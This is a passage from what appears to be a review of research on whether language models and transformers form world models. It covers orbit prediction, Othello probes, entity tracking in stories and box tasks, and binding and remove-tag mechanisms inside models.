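The result shows that the fine-tuned network did not follow Newton's law, but it does not establish Vafa and colleagues' further conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it "constructs different laws for each sample". The five samples were random draws from one pool of test points, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If those predictions fit no short formula, the search could easily return a different bad formula each time.

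A simpler setting still did not yield the law of gravity. When each system had only two bodies of similar mass and the test was easier, the formula was m₁/eʳ.

The researchers also tested three general-purpose language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from an orbit and the size of the force at ten of them, labelled only as "outcome", and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results across five solar systems were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied or failed to carry out hundreds of calculations, but the test is too small to tell which.

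### Othello boards with the same legal moves

For Othello, each small task assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to every board. One score measures whether different move orders that lead to the same board get the same prediction, and a second measures whether different boards get different predictions. A perfect score is 1 on both. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second, although its top move was legal 99.9% of the time.

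The second score was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. Four other kinds of network showed the same pattern. In a related test, a network learning to write out the board often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues infer that these networks recover only enough of the board to find the next move.

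This result is compatible with the evidence that probes can decode the board from Othello-GPT and that interventions show the network uses it. A network can represent both the board and the set of legal moves, just as the taxi network groups intersections by their legal turns and still has an accurate map. Othello-GPT's activations also carry information about the last move, so two move orders that reach the same board produce different activations. Fine-tuning on 100 arbitrary labels can make the network's outputs depend on those differences. The test requires the board to outweigh everything else in the activations, which is a much stricter requirement than that the activations represent the board.

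The paper's own figures are another reason for caution. A transformer with no Othello training, fine-tuned on the same small tasks, scored 0.71 and 0.84, which was no worse than the Othello-trained transformer on the first measure and better on the second. Yet when the task was to say which colour had more discs, the Othello-trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. Training on Othello had evidently taught it something useful about the board that the probe's scores did not reflect.

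Vafa and colleagues report that the scores correlate with performance on three such tasks, but they give only the size of the correlation, not its direction. The correlations with accuracy calculated from their tables are negative for all three tasks (−0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), so networks with better combined scores tended to do worse. Much of this pattern is due to one untrained network with an extreme score. Even so, the figures do not support using the scores to predict how well a network will transfer.

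### Fine-tuning can erase what it is meant to reveal

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared the fine-tuned network with the original. They trained a linear probe to read the force from the original network's activations, then tested it on 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution:

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
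|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. Afterwards, the neurons that had changed most carried less information about the planet's speed and its distance from the star, but information about mass remained. For Jupiter, the network predicted a force pointing roughly away from the Sun. A network that has lost information about distance cannot compute an inverse-square law, so the strange formulas may result partly from damage caused by fine-tuning.

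This is good evidence that a model can fail after fine-tuning even if it had the information beforehand. The comparison is not quite fair, because the linear probe learned from 10,000 varied examples, whereas all the stars in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. Some of the gap may come from the narrower data. Internò and colleagues also recovered only part of Newton's law. Their best formula from the probe's output was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, without the product of the masses.

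It is also unclear whether a network from which one can read the force has learned anything Newtonian. Let r_t be a planet's position at step t and Δt the time between steps. If the steps are short, the planet's acceleration is approximately

a_t ≈ (r_{t+1} − 2r_t + r_{t−1}) / Δt².

The acceleration can be estimated as a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one. A linear probe could therefore read the acceleration, and so the force per unit of mass, from any network that represents the recent positions and a good prediction of the next, even if the network made that prediction by continuing an ellipse. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the force would not be emergent, because a simple function could compute it from the input and output. A better test would be to edit the force in the activations and see whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly.

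### Changing the tokens, the context and the objective

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined how the network receives positions as a possible cause of the failure. Each coordinate is divided into 7,000 bins with separate tokens, and the network starts with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear reading of the coordinates from the token embeddings had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit. At that level of fit, a circular orbit appears as four fuzzy clouds. Poor embeddings cannot fully explain the failure, because later layers can repair them and the network predicts orbits very accurately.

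Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates. Small errors then built up quickly when the network ran on its own predictions, sometimes sending the planet into the Sun, so they added noise to the positions during training to teach the network to correct such errors. They also varied how many past positions it could see:

| Past positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
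|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long context, the network represented the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's model, and predicted better over long stretches. With only two positions, it represented the gravitational force. Two successive positions are enough for Newton's mechanics because they give the current position and approximately the velocity.

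The formula for acceleration explains much of this result. Rearranged, it gives the next position as 2r_t − r_{t−1} + a_tΔt². A network that sees only two positions has to compute something equivalent to the last term to predict well. The experiment also made the problem easier by using a single central star of fixed mass, so the network never had to infer a mass. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to compute the force, but also that ordinary training on long sequences favours the ellipse, which suits the prediction task better.

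In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (November 2026) kept the tokens and the long context but changed the training objective. In one version, the network also had to predict the planet's angular momentum, a quantity computed from its position, velocity and mass that stays constant along an orbit. When the network ran on its own predictions for 128 steps, this added task reduced the average squared error in position from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units across five training runs. The network did not use the extra output when forecasting, so the added task had improved next-token prediction itself. However, some other quantity might have helped as well, since angular momentum beat a control quantity, which varies along the orbit, in only three of the five runs.

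Christou and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning test, with 25 labelled forces per orbit. They scored the direction of the predicted force by the cosine of its angle to the true direction, which is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they are at right angles. The ordinary network averaged 0.34 and the best version 0.54. The best version predicted movements relative to the star and was also trained on a task similar to the next-state prediction that Teoh and colleagues used on taxi routes. When the star's mass doubled, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41 without further fine-tuning. These results show better transfer but not that the network recovered Newton's law, because they come from a single pretraining run and the direction of the force at a given position does not depend on mass.

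## Objects in stories: who has what, and where

The Othello, taxi and orbit networks each learned from data about a single artificial world, so keeping track of that world could help predict almost every token. In ordinary training text, beakers, boxes and footballs come up only occasionally. *Entity tracking* means following where things are and what has happened to them as a text proceeds. Researchers can test it by asking the model where an object ended up, or by trying to read the object's location from the activations after each sentence. In this section, "world model" means a representation of the state, including who has what and where it is.

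### Beakers and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tried the second approach on BART and T5, two transformers pretrained on ordinary text. They then trained both models further on two kinds of text. The Alchemy texts list the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The TextWorld texts record a player's moves in an adventure game with rooms, doors and chests.

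"Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models" borrows from linguistics the idea of an information state, the set of situations that a text leaves open. A sentence can rule out situations involving things it doesn't mention. For example, "the only thing in the chest is a key" implies that the apple isn't in the chest, but leaves open whether someone has eaten it. For TextWorld, the paper's linear probe therefore had to label statements as true, false or unknown.

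On T5, the probe got the contents of 75.5% of beakers in Alchemy right. In TextWorld, it got every fact right for 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects. It got every fact in a whole state right less often, in 14.3% of Alchemy states and 53.8% of TextWorld states.

The probe decoded a beaker's final contents from the activations for the words that first described it, and was most accurate at the word for its colour. This is possible because BART and T5 process the input in both directions, so the activations for an early word can reflect a later sentence. In most current language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations at a beaker's first mention cannot contain its final state.

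Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalyzed the Alchemy results. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so in 62.7% of cases the right answer was the beaker's initial contents. In another 24.9%, the beaker was empty, which can be inferred from an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what the beaker held before. The probe was right in 86.8% of these two kinds of cases, but in only 3.1% of the rest, where it had to combine the initial contents with what happened later. In TextWorld, a baseline that ignored the story and gave the most common answer for each statement scored 88.5%.

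Li and colleagues had also intervened on T5's activations. They took a text in which someone drains one beaker, and replaced the activations for a second beaker's description with those from a text in which someone drains the second beaker. The combined activations, which no actual text had produced, should describe two empty beakers. T5's next instruction made sense with both beakers empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited versions. Kim and Schuster object that the second beaker was always drained, so the edit may have carried over a trace of the word "drain" rather than a record of the contents. The result does show that the activations at a beaker's description contain something that marks it as empty and affects what the model writes, but not that the model could work out the result of pouring two units of red into one of green.

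### Boxes, and the case for code

Because a failed probe is hard to interpret, Kim and Schuster asked models directly what boxes contained. Each text describes seven boxes and up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them. Suppose Box 6 holds a glass and a knife. Someone moves the glass to Box 4, then moves a guitar from Box 2 to Box 6. The model has to complete "Box 6 contains" with only the guitar and the knife.

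GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, mostly repeated the boxes' initial contents. So did Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. GPT-3.5 did better than a baseline that guessed among objects mentioned together with the box, and after seven operations on one box it still listed the contents correctly more than a quarter of the time. All the GPT-3.5 models tested had trained on a lot of computer code. One of them beat the GPT-3 models without any training on human feedback, which suggests that the code was the cause. Code is full of variables whose values change, so learning to predict it may teach a model to keep track of them.

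OpenAI had published little about how it trained these models, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared open models with versions of the same models given extra training on code. The extra code clearly helped the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, but helped the 7-billion-parameter one little. It also clearly helped a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had received two trillion tokens of code. Extra training on mathematics did not help consistently. The best model was right 64.9% of the time on boxes that at least one operation had affected.

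A 2023 study trained the ordinary T5 on the box task, along with a network of the same design that started from random weights. T5 became nearly perfect, while the other network mostly answered that the box was empty. Pretraining on text had given T5 something it needed for the task, though not enough to do it without further training.

### Stories that people can follow

In August 2026, Drożdż and Heilbron argued in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* that the box task is closer to running a program than to reading. They wrote templates for short stories about someone tidying a room, at five levels of complexity. In a first-level story, Dora puts a book into a basket. In a fourth-level story, Anna puts a postcard into a box, moves a scarf from a basket to a drawer, finds a watch in the drawer and puts it into the box. Fifth-level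 stories have four objects and four containers.

They also tested 48 people on the first four levels. Participants had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer a question about where one object was. They averaged 75.3% accuracy when they had to supply the location and 79.3% when they chose between two. Accuracy at supplying the location fell from 87.2% at the first level to 65.0% at the fourth. The decline did not depend on how recently the story had mentioned the object, so the number of things to follow, rather than the length of the story, seems to have caused it.

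A model's choice between two locations was measured by comparing the probabilities it gave to two continuations of the story. After Dora has put a photo into a bag, for example, she can take it out of the bag or out of the drawer. The model is right if it gives the correct continuation the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. This method suits models that have learned only to predict text, since they may not answer a question even if they have the information.

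The smallest model in the Pythia family, with 70 million parameters, scored 53.5%, and the largest, with 12 billion, scored 89.6%. According to Drożdż and Heilbron, accuracy reached human level at 410 million parameters. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, were almost always right at every level. Training OLMo 2, another open family, to follow instructions greatly improved its answers to direct questions, but not its choice of continuation. In the one-billion-parameter model, accuracy in choosing the continuation fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The model could evidently track objects before it learned to answer questions about them.

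A model might instead predict an object's location from what usually goes where. Keys, for example, are often in boxes. In other stories, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words such as "pothlard", or with things that nobody could put in a drawer, such as a skyscraper or justice. The models assigned these texts far lower probabilities, but their accuracy stayed within three percentage points of that on the original stories.

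These results contradict the claim that entity tracking appears only in models with billions of parameters and heavy training on code. The 410-million-parameter Pythia is less than a tenth the size of the smallest model that passed the box task in the 2024 comparison, and it was trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them ordinary language. The results don't show whether a model could learn to track objects without any code, because the training data for both Pythia and OLMo 2 included some.

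The stories are also easier than they look, which probably explains some of the difference from the box task. In several of the pairs of continuations that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the wrong one names a container that the story never mentioned, such as Dora's drawer. A model could reject it just by preferring containers it has already read about. Their example stories also always name an object's new container in the sentence that moves it, so the rule "take the last container this object went into" answers every question, whether the object is a postcard or a pothlard. Following that rule is a modest form of tracking, since the model has to ignore the other objects and the earlier container. But these stories don't require the inference in the story of Mary's ball, that a carried thing moves with its carrier. In the box task, by contrast, the contents of a box may depend on several operations.

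The comparison with people favors people in some ways and the models in others. Drożdż and Heilbron dropped participants who scored below 50% on a task, and people saw a larger share of easy stories than the models did, so the human averages are, if anything, too high. But people read under time pressure, whereas a transformer can draw on every word of the story when it answers. Kim and Schuster had suggested that a fair test would let people reread the text, and they reported no trouble with their own box task when rereading was possible.

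### Longer stories

A model that gets a four-sentence story right may still fail to follow a longer plot. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tested whether models could detect plot holes added to real short stories. They took a fact from a story's first act, had a model rewrite the story as though the fact were false, and joined the original first act to the rewritten later ones. Human readers checked that the result contradicted itself. On stories averaging about 2,700 words, nearly all the leading models of early 2025 did little better than chance at telling flawed stories from intact ones, and more reasoning before answering did not reliably help.

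Later models improved but still had trouble staying consistent over a long story. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) had language models narrate interactive stories based on 100 film plots. A second model played one of the film's characters and tried to break the story, for instance by acting as if it already had a key that was in a locked room. After every turn, a separate checker compared the narration with a list of established facts. GPT-5.2, the best of the six narrators, got through 20 turns without a confirmed conflict in only 42% of runs. The checker also ended a run if the narrator broke a rule of the plot or ignored what the player did, so not all the failures concern the state of the world, but contradictions of established facts were the most common kind. Even these don't show whether the model had lost track of the facts, because a narrator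 may have kept track of the locked door and still gone along with an insistent player.

### The ball after every sentence

Questions at the end of a story test only the final state. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, cited earlier for a decoder that worked out the state itself, is mainly about recovering the whole sequence of states. It uses the bAbI stories, which Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. A simulator moves characters and objects between rooms and writes a sentence for each event, so the true state is known at every point. Some of the original questions are about the past, such as where an apple was before it was in the kitchen.

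An object's location in these stories follows from two simpler facts, who is holding it and where that person is. Let H_t be the holder after sentence t, P_t(H_t) the holder's location, and O_t the object's location. Then

O_t = P_t(H_t) if somebody holds the object,

O_t = O_{t−1} if nobody does.

At the start, every location is unknown. This is the rule applied to Mary's ball, with the extra sentence that sends her on to the kitchen:

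| Sentence | Mary's location | Holder | Ball's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary picks up the ball. | unknown | Mary | unknown |
| She walks to the garden. | garden | Mary | garden, because Mary is there |
| She puts the ball down. | garden | nobody | garden, as before |
| She goes to the kitchen. | kitchen | nobody | garden, as before |

When given the true holders and the people's true locations, the rule located every object correctly in 1,200 test stories. All the errors therefore come from decoding the holders and the people's locations.

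The decoder received the activations of Qwen2.5-7B at the full stop of each sentence, from a middle layer. Several versions of it gave very different results:

| Version of the decoder | Object locations correct | Stories with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for object locations, one sentence at a time | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| People and holders, one sentence at a time, then the rule | 46.2% | 0.1% |
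| The same, with a fixed tendency for things to stay put | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| The same, with changes that depend on the sentence | 98.1% | 82.8% |

All but the linear probe use a small network with one hidden layer. The last version considers every possible sequence of states y₁, y₂, … for a person's location or an object's holder, and picks the sequence with the highest score:

score = π(y₁) + Σ u_t(y_t) + Σ [A(y_{t−1}, y_t) + B_t(y_{t−1}, y_t)].

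Here π scores the starting state, and u_t scores how well the activations after sentence t fit a given state. A is the general tendency to stay or change, and B_t adjusts it to what sentence t describes. B_t should favour moving Mary to the garden after "Mary walks to the garden" and leaving her where she is after "John picks up the milk". Because the decoder scores whole sequences, a later sentence can correct the state decoded for an earlier one. When the decoder could use only the text so far, it still got 97.3% of object locations right.

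### Who is keeping track?

Decoding people and holders one sentence at a time scored only about four points higher than the linear probe's 42.0%, as the second row of the table shows. This is evidence against the idea that Qwen keeps a record of people and holders and that the linear probe scored low because it looked for the wrong facts, as the first Othello probes had. The decoder got people's locations right 50.9% of the time when it treated each sentence separately, and 98.7% once it also modelled changes between sentences.

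The difference came from giving the decoder a memory. It needs only the latest event from the activations, and works out the rest using its memory and hand-written rule. The input embeddings of each sentence also supply that event, which explains why the decoder scores 98.5% from them alone.

A comparison across models supports this reading. Accuracy stayed between 97.2% and 98.7% with activations from five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and it was slightly higher for the smallest model than for the largest. Drożdż and Heilbron found that tracking improves markedly with size over a similar range in Pythia models. If accuracy measured how well the language model tracks objects, it should also rise somewhat with size, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for improvement.

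The low scores are more informative about Qwen than the high ones. One version of the decoder modelled changes between sentences but predicted object locations directly, without the rule. To get the ball right when Mary walks to the garden, it needed some sign in the activations at that full stop that the ball had moved too. That sign could have been there if Qwen updated the ball's location as it read, but the decoder reached only 51.5%. So Qwen probably does not gather all the objects' locations at the end of each sentence, at least not in a form that a small network can read.

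The model can still answer correctly, because it can return to the earlier sentences when a question comes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that models do roughly this with boxes. A decoder that reads the model only at full stops would miss this process. If Qwen does the same, the decoder would have assembled the history of states in its stories, and the experiment doesn't show whether Qwen still represents where the ball was two sentences ago.

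Sentences with pronouns would make a better test. The sentences in these bAbI tasks name the person who acts, so each one describes its event completely. If the sentence were "She puts the ball down", a decoder given only its embeddings could not determine whether "she" was Mary or Sandra. If the decoder did much better with the language model's activations, the model would have contributed at least the identity of "she". Showing that the model also contributed the ball's location would require removing the decoder's memory and rule.

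## Boxes and their contents: how a model applies a change

Tang and colleagues looked inside language models doing Kim and Schuster's box task to find out how the models work out where objects are after a change. Here, a "world model" is a representation of the state, meaning which objects are in which boxes, and each operation on a box is a transition.

Tang and colleagues call the three kinds of operation PUT, REMOVE and MOVE. One of their texts has one of each, and they affect three of its seven boxes:

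| Sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (opening description) | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1. | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2. | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1. | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should list the peach, the watch and the apple, in any order.

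### Binding an object to its box

Before anything changes, the model has to represent that the peach is in Box 1 and the clock is in Box 2. Researchers call this internal link between an object and its box *binding*.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds the same kind of tag to both members of a pair. The activations for a country a in pair k would then be a sum:

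activations = f(a) + b(k)

Here f(a) encodes the country and b(k) is the pair's tag, which doesn't depend on the country. To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then added it to the activations for the first country and subtracted it from those for the second. If the model matches people to countries by their tags, it should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. In a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Swapping the tags of both the people and the countries restored accuracy to 97% and 99%, and using random vectors instead of the tags barely reduced it.

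Feng and Steinhardt also changed the position signals of the two names as if the names had traded places in the text. The answers hardly changed, so the model was matching tags rather than selecting the nearest country. They found such tags in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, although one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

### Four groups of attention heads

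The next question is how a model gets from "Box F contains the" to the right object. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced this in Llama-7B, using seven lettered boxes with one object each and no operations. They replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with outputs from an unrelated text and noted which replacements lowered the probability of the right answer. This identified 72 heads in four groups, which work in this order:

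| Group | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| D, "structure readers" | the box's label in the description | gathers information from the phrase around the label |
| C, "position detectors" | the box's label in the question | looks back to the earlier label and picks up the object's place in the order |
| B, "position transmitters" | the last token | carries that place to the end of the text |
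| A, "value fetchers" | the last token, in later layers | attends to the object in that place and raises its probability |

With every other head's output replaced by its average, these 72 heads still gave the right object 66% of the time, the same as the whole model. Random sets of 72 heads almost never gave the right object. The structure readers' role is less certain than the other groups' roles, because the only evidence for it is what these heads attend to.

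An intervention showed that the middle two groups of heads pass on a box's position in the order, not its label or the object in it. Suppose a text puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks what is in Box X. The researchers ran the model on a second text that asked about its third box, and copied the outputs of these heads into the run on the first text. The answer tended to change from "document" to "cross", the third object in the first text.

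Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found the same pattern in larger models and described it in general terms. The model makes two copies of a tag. One copy, the address, is stored with information that may be needed later. The other, the pointer, appears at the token where the question makes that information relevant. Attention matches the pointer to the address and copies the information to the pointer's token. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to name the drink that one of them believes is in a container. In Llama-3-70B, the final token held a pointer between layers 34 and 52 and the name of the drink only after layer 56. They copied the pointer from a story whose answer was the first drink, tea, into one whose answer was the second drink, coffee. The model answered "beer", the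 first drink in the story it was completing.

They suggest that training might produce this arrangement because a model cannot predict which question will come, and working out the answers to all possible questions in advance would be wasteful. Storing information under an address lets the model retrieve it for whichever question comes.

A model can't reliably find an item in a long list by its position alone. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) compared three ways a model might find the right item. Suppose a text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea. The researchers copy in the final activations from another text, where the question is about Ann, who comes second and loves pie. If those activations point to second place in the order, the answer should become "jam". If they point to the name Ann, it should be "ale", and if they point directly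 to the answer word, it should be "pie".

All three happened. In a list of 20 groups, order nearly always decided the answer at the beginning and the end, but it accounted for only about 20% of cases in the middle, where the signal also spread to neighbouring groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the score of item i as a sum:

score(i) = w_P · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_L · 1(i = i_L) + w_R · 1(i = i_R)

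The first term is a bell curve around the place i_P, and it is wider in the middle of the list. The other two terms apply only to the items picked out by the name (i_L) and by the direct pointer (i_R). This formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula with only an exact place in the order scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all items as equally likely. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

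### A running record or assembly at the question

None of these binding experiments involves a change of state. Tang and colleagues added state changes and compared two hypotheses. A model might keep a running record of all seven boxes and update it after every operation, or it might leave the operations unapplied until the question names a box, then collect what is relevant to that box.

Three sets of linear probes used CodeLlama-13B's activations at the final "the". The first was trained to predict each object's location from eight options, the seven boxes and "not present". The second was trained to predict only whether each object was in the box in question. For objects that the text mentions, the first set's accuracy stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the second's came close to 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). The third set identified very accurately which objects the text had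 mentioned. So the final token carries some information about everything in the text, but does not encode which objects are in which box, except for the box in question. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-70B.

Tang and colleagues also looked for a running record at tokens other than the last. Probes at the full stop after the last operation did no better. Other probes tested the box numbers within the operations. After "Put the watch into Box 1", for example, the token "1" might hold the contents of Box 1 so far. Probes there found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they identified as present were in it. At the final "the", the figures were 63% and 57%. The model therefore seems to compute a box's contents mainly after the question. These figures also show that an accuracy near 0.9 overstates how well the probes work, because most of the objects a text mentions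 are not in the box in question and "no" is usually right.

The probe results fit a model that combines all the operations in parallel at the last token, rather than one that goes through them in order, layer by layer. If the model went in order, an early layer would hold only the peach for Box 1 in the example, a later one the peach and the watch, and a still later one all three objects. Probes for the earlier contents should then do best in earlier layers. Instead, they did best in about the same layers as probes for the final contents, though they performed worse. Parallel processing would explain this, since the earlier and final contents partly overlap. Researchers have found step-by-step processing in small models trained specifically on permutations. Tang and colleagues suspect the difference arises because the operations in their task name the objects, so a model can collect the names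 without working out the states in between.

The main weakness of this evidence is that CodeLlama is bad at the task. When one operation had affected a non-empty box, it listed the box's exact contents only 12.6% of the time, and after seven such operations only 2.4%. Llama-3.1-70B is much better, but only when the prompt includes worked examples. After one relevant operation, it was right 28.8% of the time when it just continued the text and 91.3% when the prompt began with two examples. The probes for all seven boxes used prompts without examples. Matsutani and colleagues found that worked examples can make a model use a map that it otherwise doesn't use, so Llama might process the boxes differently when it does the task well.

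### PUT: one more binding

To see how a model handles PUT, Tang and colleagues looked for the heads that retrieve an object from the opening description and those that retrieve an object added later. Both sets fell into the same four groups. The two sets shared many heads in the two groups that act at the last token. The structure readers mostly differed, but those from one set could largely replace those from the other. Order information also travelled through the same dimensions of the residual stream in both cases.

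The model treats "Put the watch into Box 1" much like another line of the description. It binds the watch to Box 1 just as it bound the peach in the opening, without rewriting an entry for the box, and must retrieve both objects when asked what the box contains. CodeLlama often failed to list both. After a single PUT, the first object it named was right 91% of the time, but its full list was right only about 19% of the time, because it usually gave either the original contents or the new ones, but not both.

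### The remove tag

REMOVE cannot work the same way, because another binding would only make the jar easier to retrieve. The model has to make the removed object less likely to appear in the answer, even though the text has mentioned it twice.

Tang and colleagues first compared texts with and without a sentence describing a removal. Adding the sentence raised the model's scores for most of the objects in the text, probably because it made clearer that the next word should be one of them. The scores of removed objects rose least, so those objects fell in the ranking. They fell further when the removal concerned the box in question than when it concerned a different box.

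To find the signal behind this, the researchers used a probe to classify whether each object had never been in a given box, was there, or had been removed. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probe could read the answer for the jar and Box 2 in the early layers at both "jar" and "2". When the researchers erased this information from the activations at "jar", the model again named the jar as one of the box's contents. Erasing it at "2" had no such effect, although the probe had been more accurate there.

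The model therefore relies on a *remove tag* attached only to the object. The tag marks the jar as gone without recording which box it was removed from. In the standard box task, every object in a text is different, so an object removed from its box is not in any other. The shortcut always gives the right answer, so accuracy scores on that task could not have revealed it.

The probe results also suggest why a model might use the cruder tag. The information at the box number became harder to read as operations increased, while the information at the object stayed about as clear. For PUT, by contrast, erasing the corresponding "exists" tag worked best at the box number, where one would expect a binding to a particular box.

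MOVE combines the two. Given "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", the model adds a remove tag to the apple and binds the apple to Box 1. If the remove tag applied at full strength to every box, the apple would disappear from Box 1 too, so the new binding must at least sometimes outweigh the tag.

### Three failures that the tag predicts

If removal doesn't depend on the box, a model should make mistakes in situations the original task leaves out. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations. In the table, "Failure" is the share of texts in which the model wrongly left out the object, and "Repair" is the share of those failures corrected by erasing the remove tag at the best single layer.

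| Situation | Right answer | Failure, 13B | Failure, 70B | Repair, 13B | Repair, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hat is in Box 3, and the text removes "the hat" from Box 0 | the hat is still in Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | Box 3 still has a pill | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | the peach is in Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

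The hat example has the highest failure rates but is the least convincing of the three. The instruction is to remove a hat from a box that does not contain one, so a cooperative reader might assume that the writer meant Box 3 and take the hat out. The example with two pills is a fairer test because its instruction has only one sensible reading. Some of its failures may have another cause, since CodeLlama often leaves objects out of a list of two or more. But erasing the tag brought the pill back in nearly three quarters of the failures, which suggests that the tag is the main cause.

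To track the peach, the model needs more than a tag that can be switched off. Removing a peach and then putting it somewhere has a different result from doing the reverse, so the model has to account for the order of the operations. Erasing the tag does not supply that order, and it repaired only 24% of the 13B model's failures. The 70B model almost never failed, so its 50% repair rate is based on only a few texts. It evidently handles order in this simple case and does not treat removal as final.

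The remove tag occurs in more than one model. The ranking test gave similar results in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models that Tang and colleagues tried, including Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which they class as not pretrained on code. In most of these models, an object also dropped further in the ranking when it was removed from the box in question than when it was removed from another. That suggests a second, box-specific mechanism that is too weak to correct the first.

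CodeLlama dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, so these failure rates are no guide to the much stronger models of late 2026. The lower rates for the 70B model suggest that failures become less common with scale. Newer research points to a similar mechanism for another kind of change. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies texts in which two boxes swap contents. It concludes that the model changes a binding locally and then looks up the answer through the binding tags, rather than recomputing the state of all the boxes after the swap.

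### Why whole stories can still be decoded

Although they seem to conflict, these results are compatible with those of the decoder described earlier, which recovered the location of every object after every sentence in the bAbI stories. Tang and colleagues trained another probe at the box numbers to read the outcome of every operation so far, instead of only the current one. It did little better than chance, whereas the probe for the current operation had been highly accurate. Each sentence's tokens hold that sentence's effect, but no single token holds the accumulated result.

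A decoder with its own memory can add up such events, as the one in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* did. The two studies used different language models and texts, so applying this result to Qwen is an inference. The paper concludes that causal interventions are needed to establish how models compute and use the state.

The remove tag may also help explain why models look so much better on the stories by Drożdż and Heilbron than on boxes. A model can say where an object ended up by following that object's latest binding, but to list what a box contains, it also has to leave out objects that are no longer there.

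### Keeping what the goal needs

Perhaps models keep part of the state up to date if they need it for their next step. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) tested this with a planning task. A text describes a row of containers, an agent's position, and the current and desired locations of the objects. The model has to write the agent's next actions, which can be moving left or right, picking something up, or putting it down.

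They distinguished versions of the state by how much each leaves out. The most general version keeps the location of every object, which is enough to predict the result of any action. A narrower one keeps only what determines how good each action is for reaching the goal, and the narrowest keeps only what determines the best next action. In one of their examples, the agent stands at a basket that holds a creature and a letter, and it should end up carrying the letter. To choose the next action, it needs to know that the letter is in this basket and is the next object it needs, but it doesn't yet need to know what is in the container at the far end of the row.

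Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters reached the goal 3% of the time when it had only two worked examples in its prompt, and 88% after further training on the task. Li and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes on the activations at the last token, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect:

| What the probe had to read | Prompt only | After training on the task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's location | 16.8 | 97.5 |
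| The objects where the agent is | 44.0 | 90.9 |
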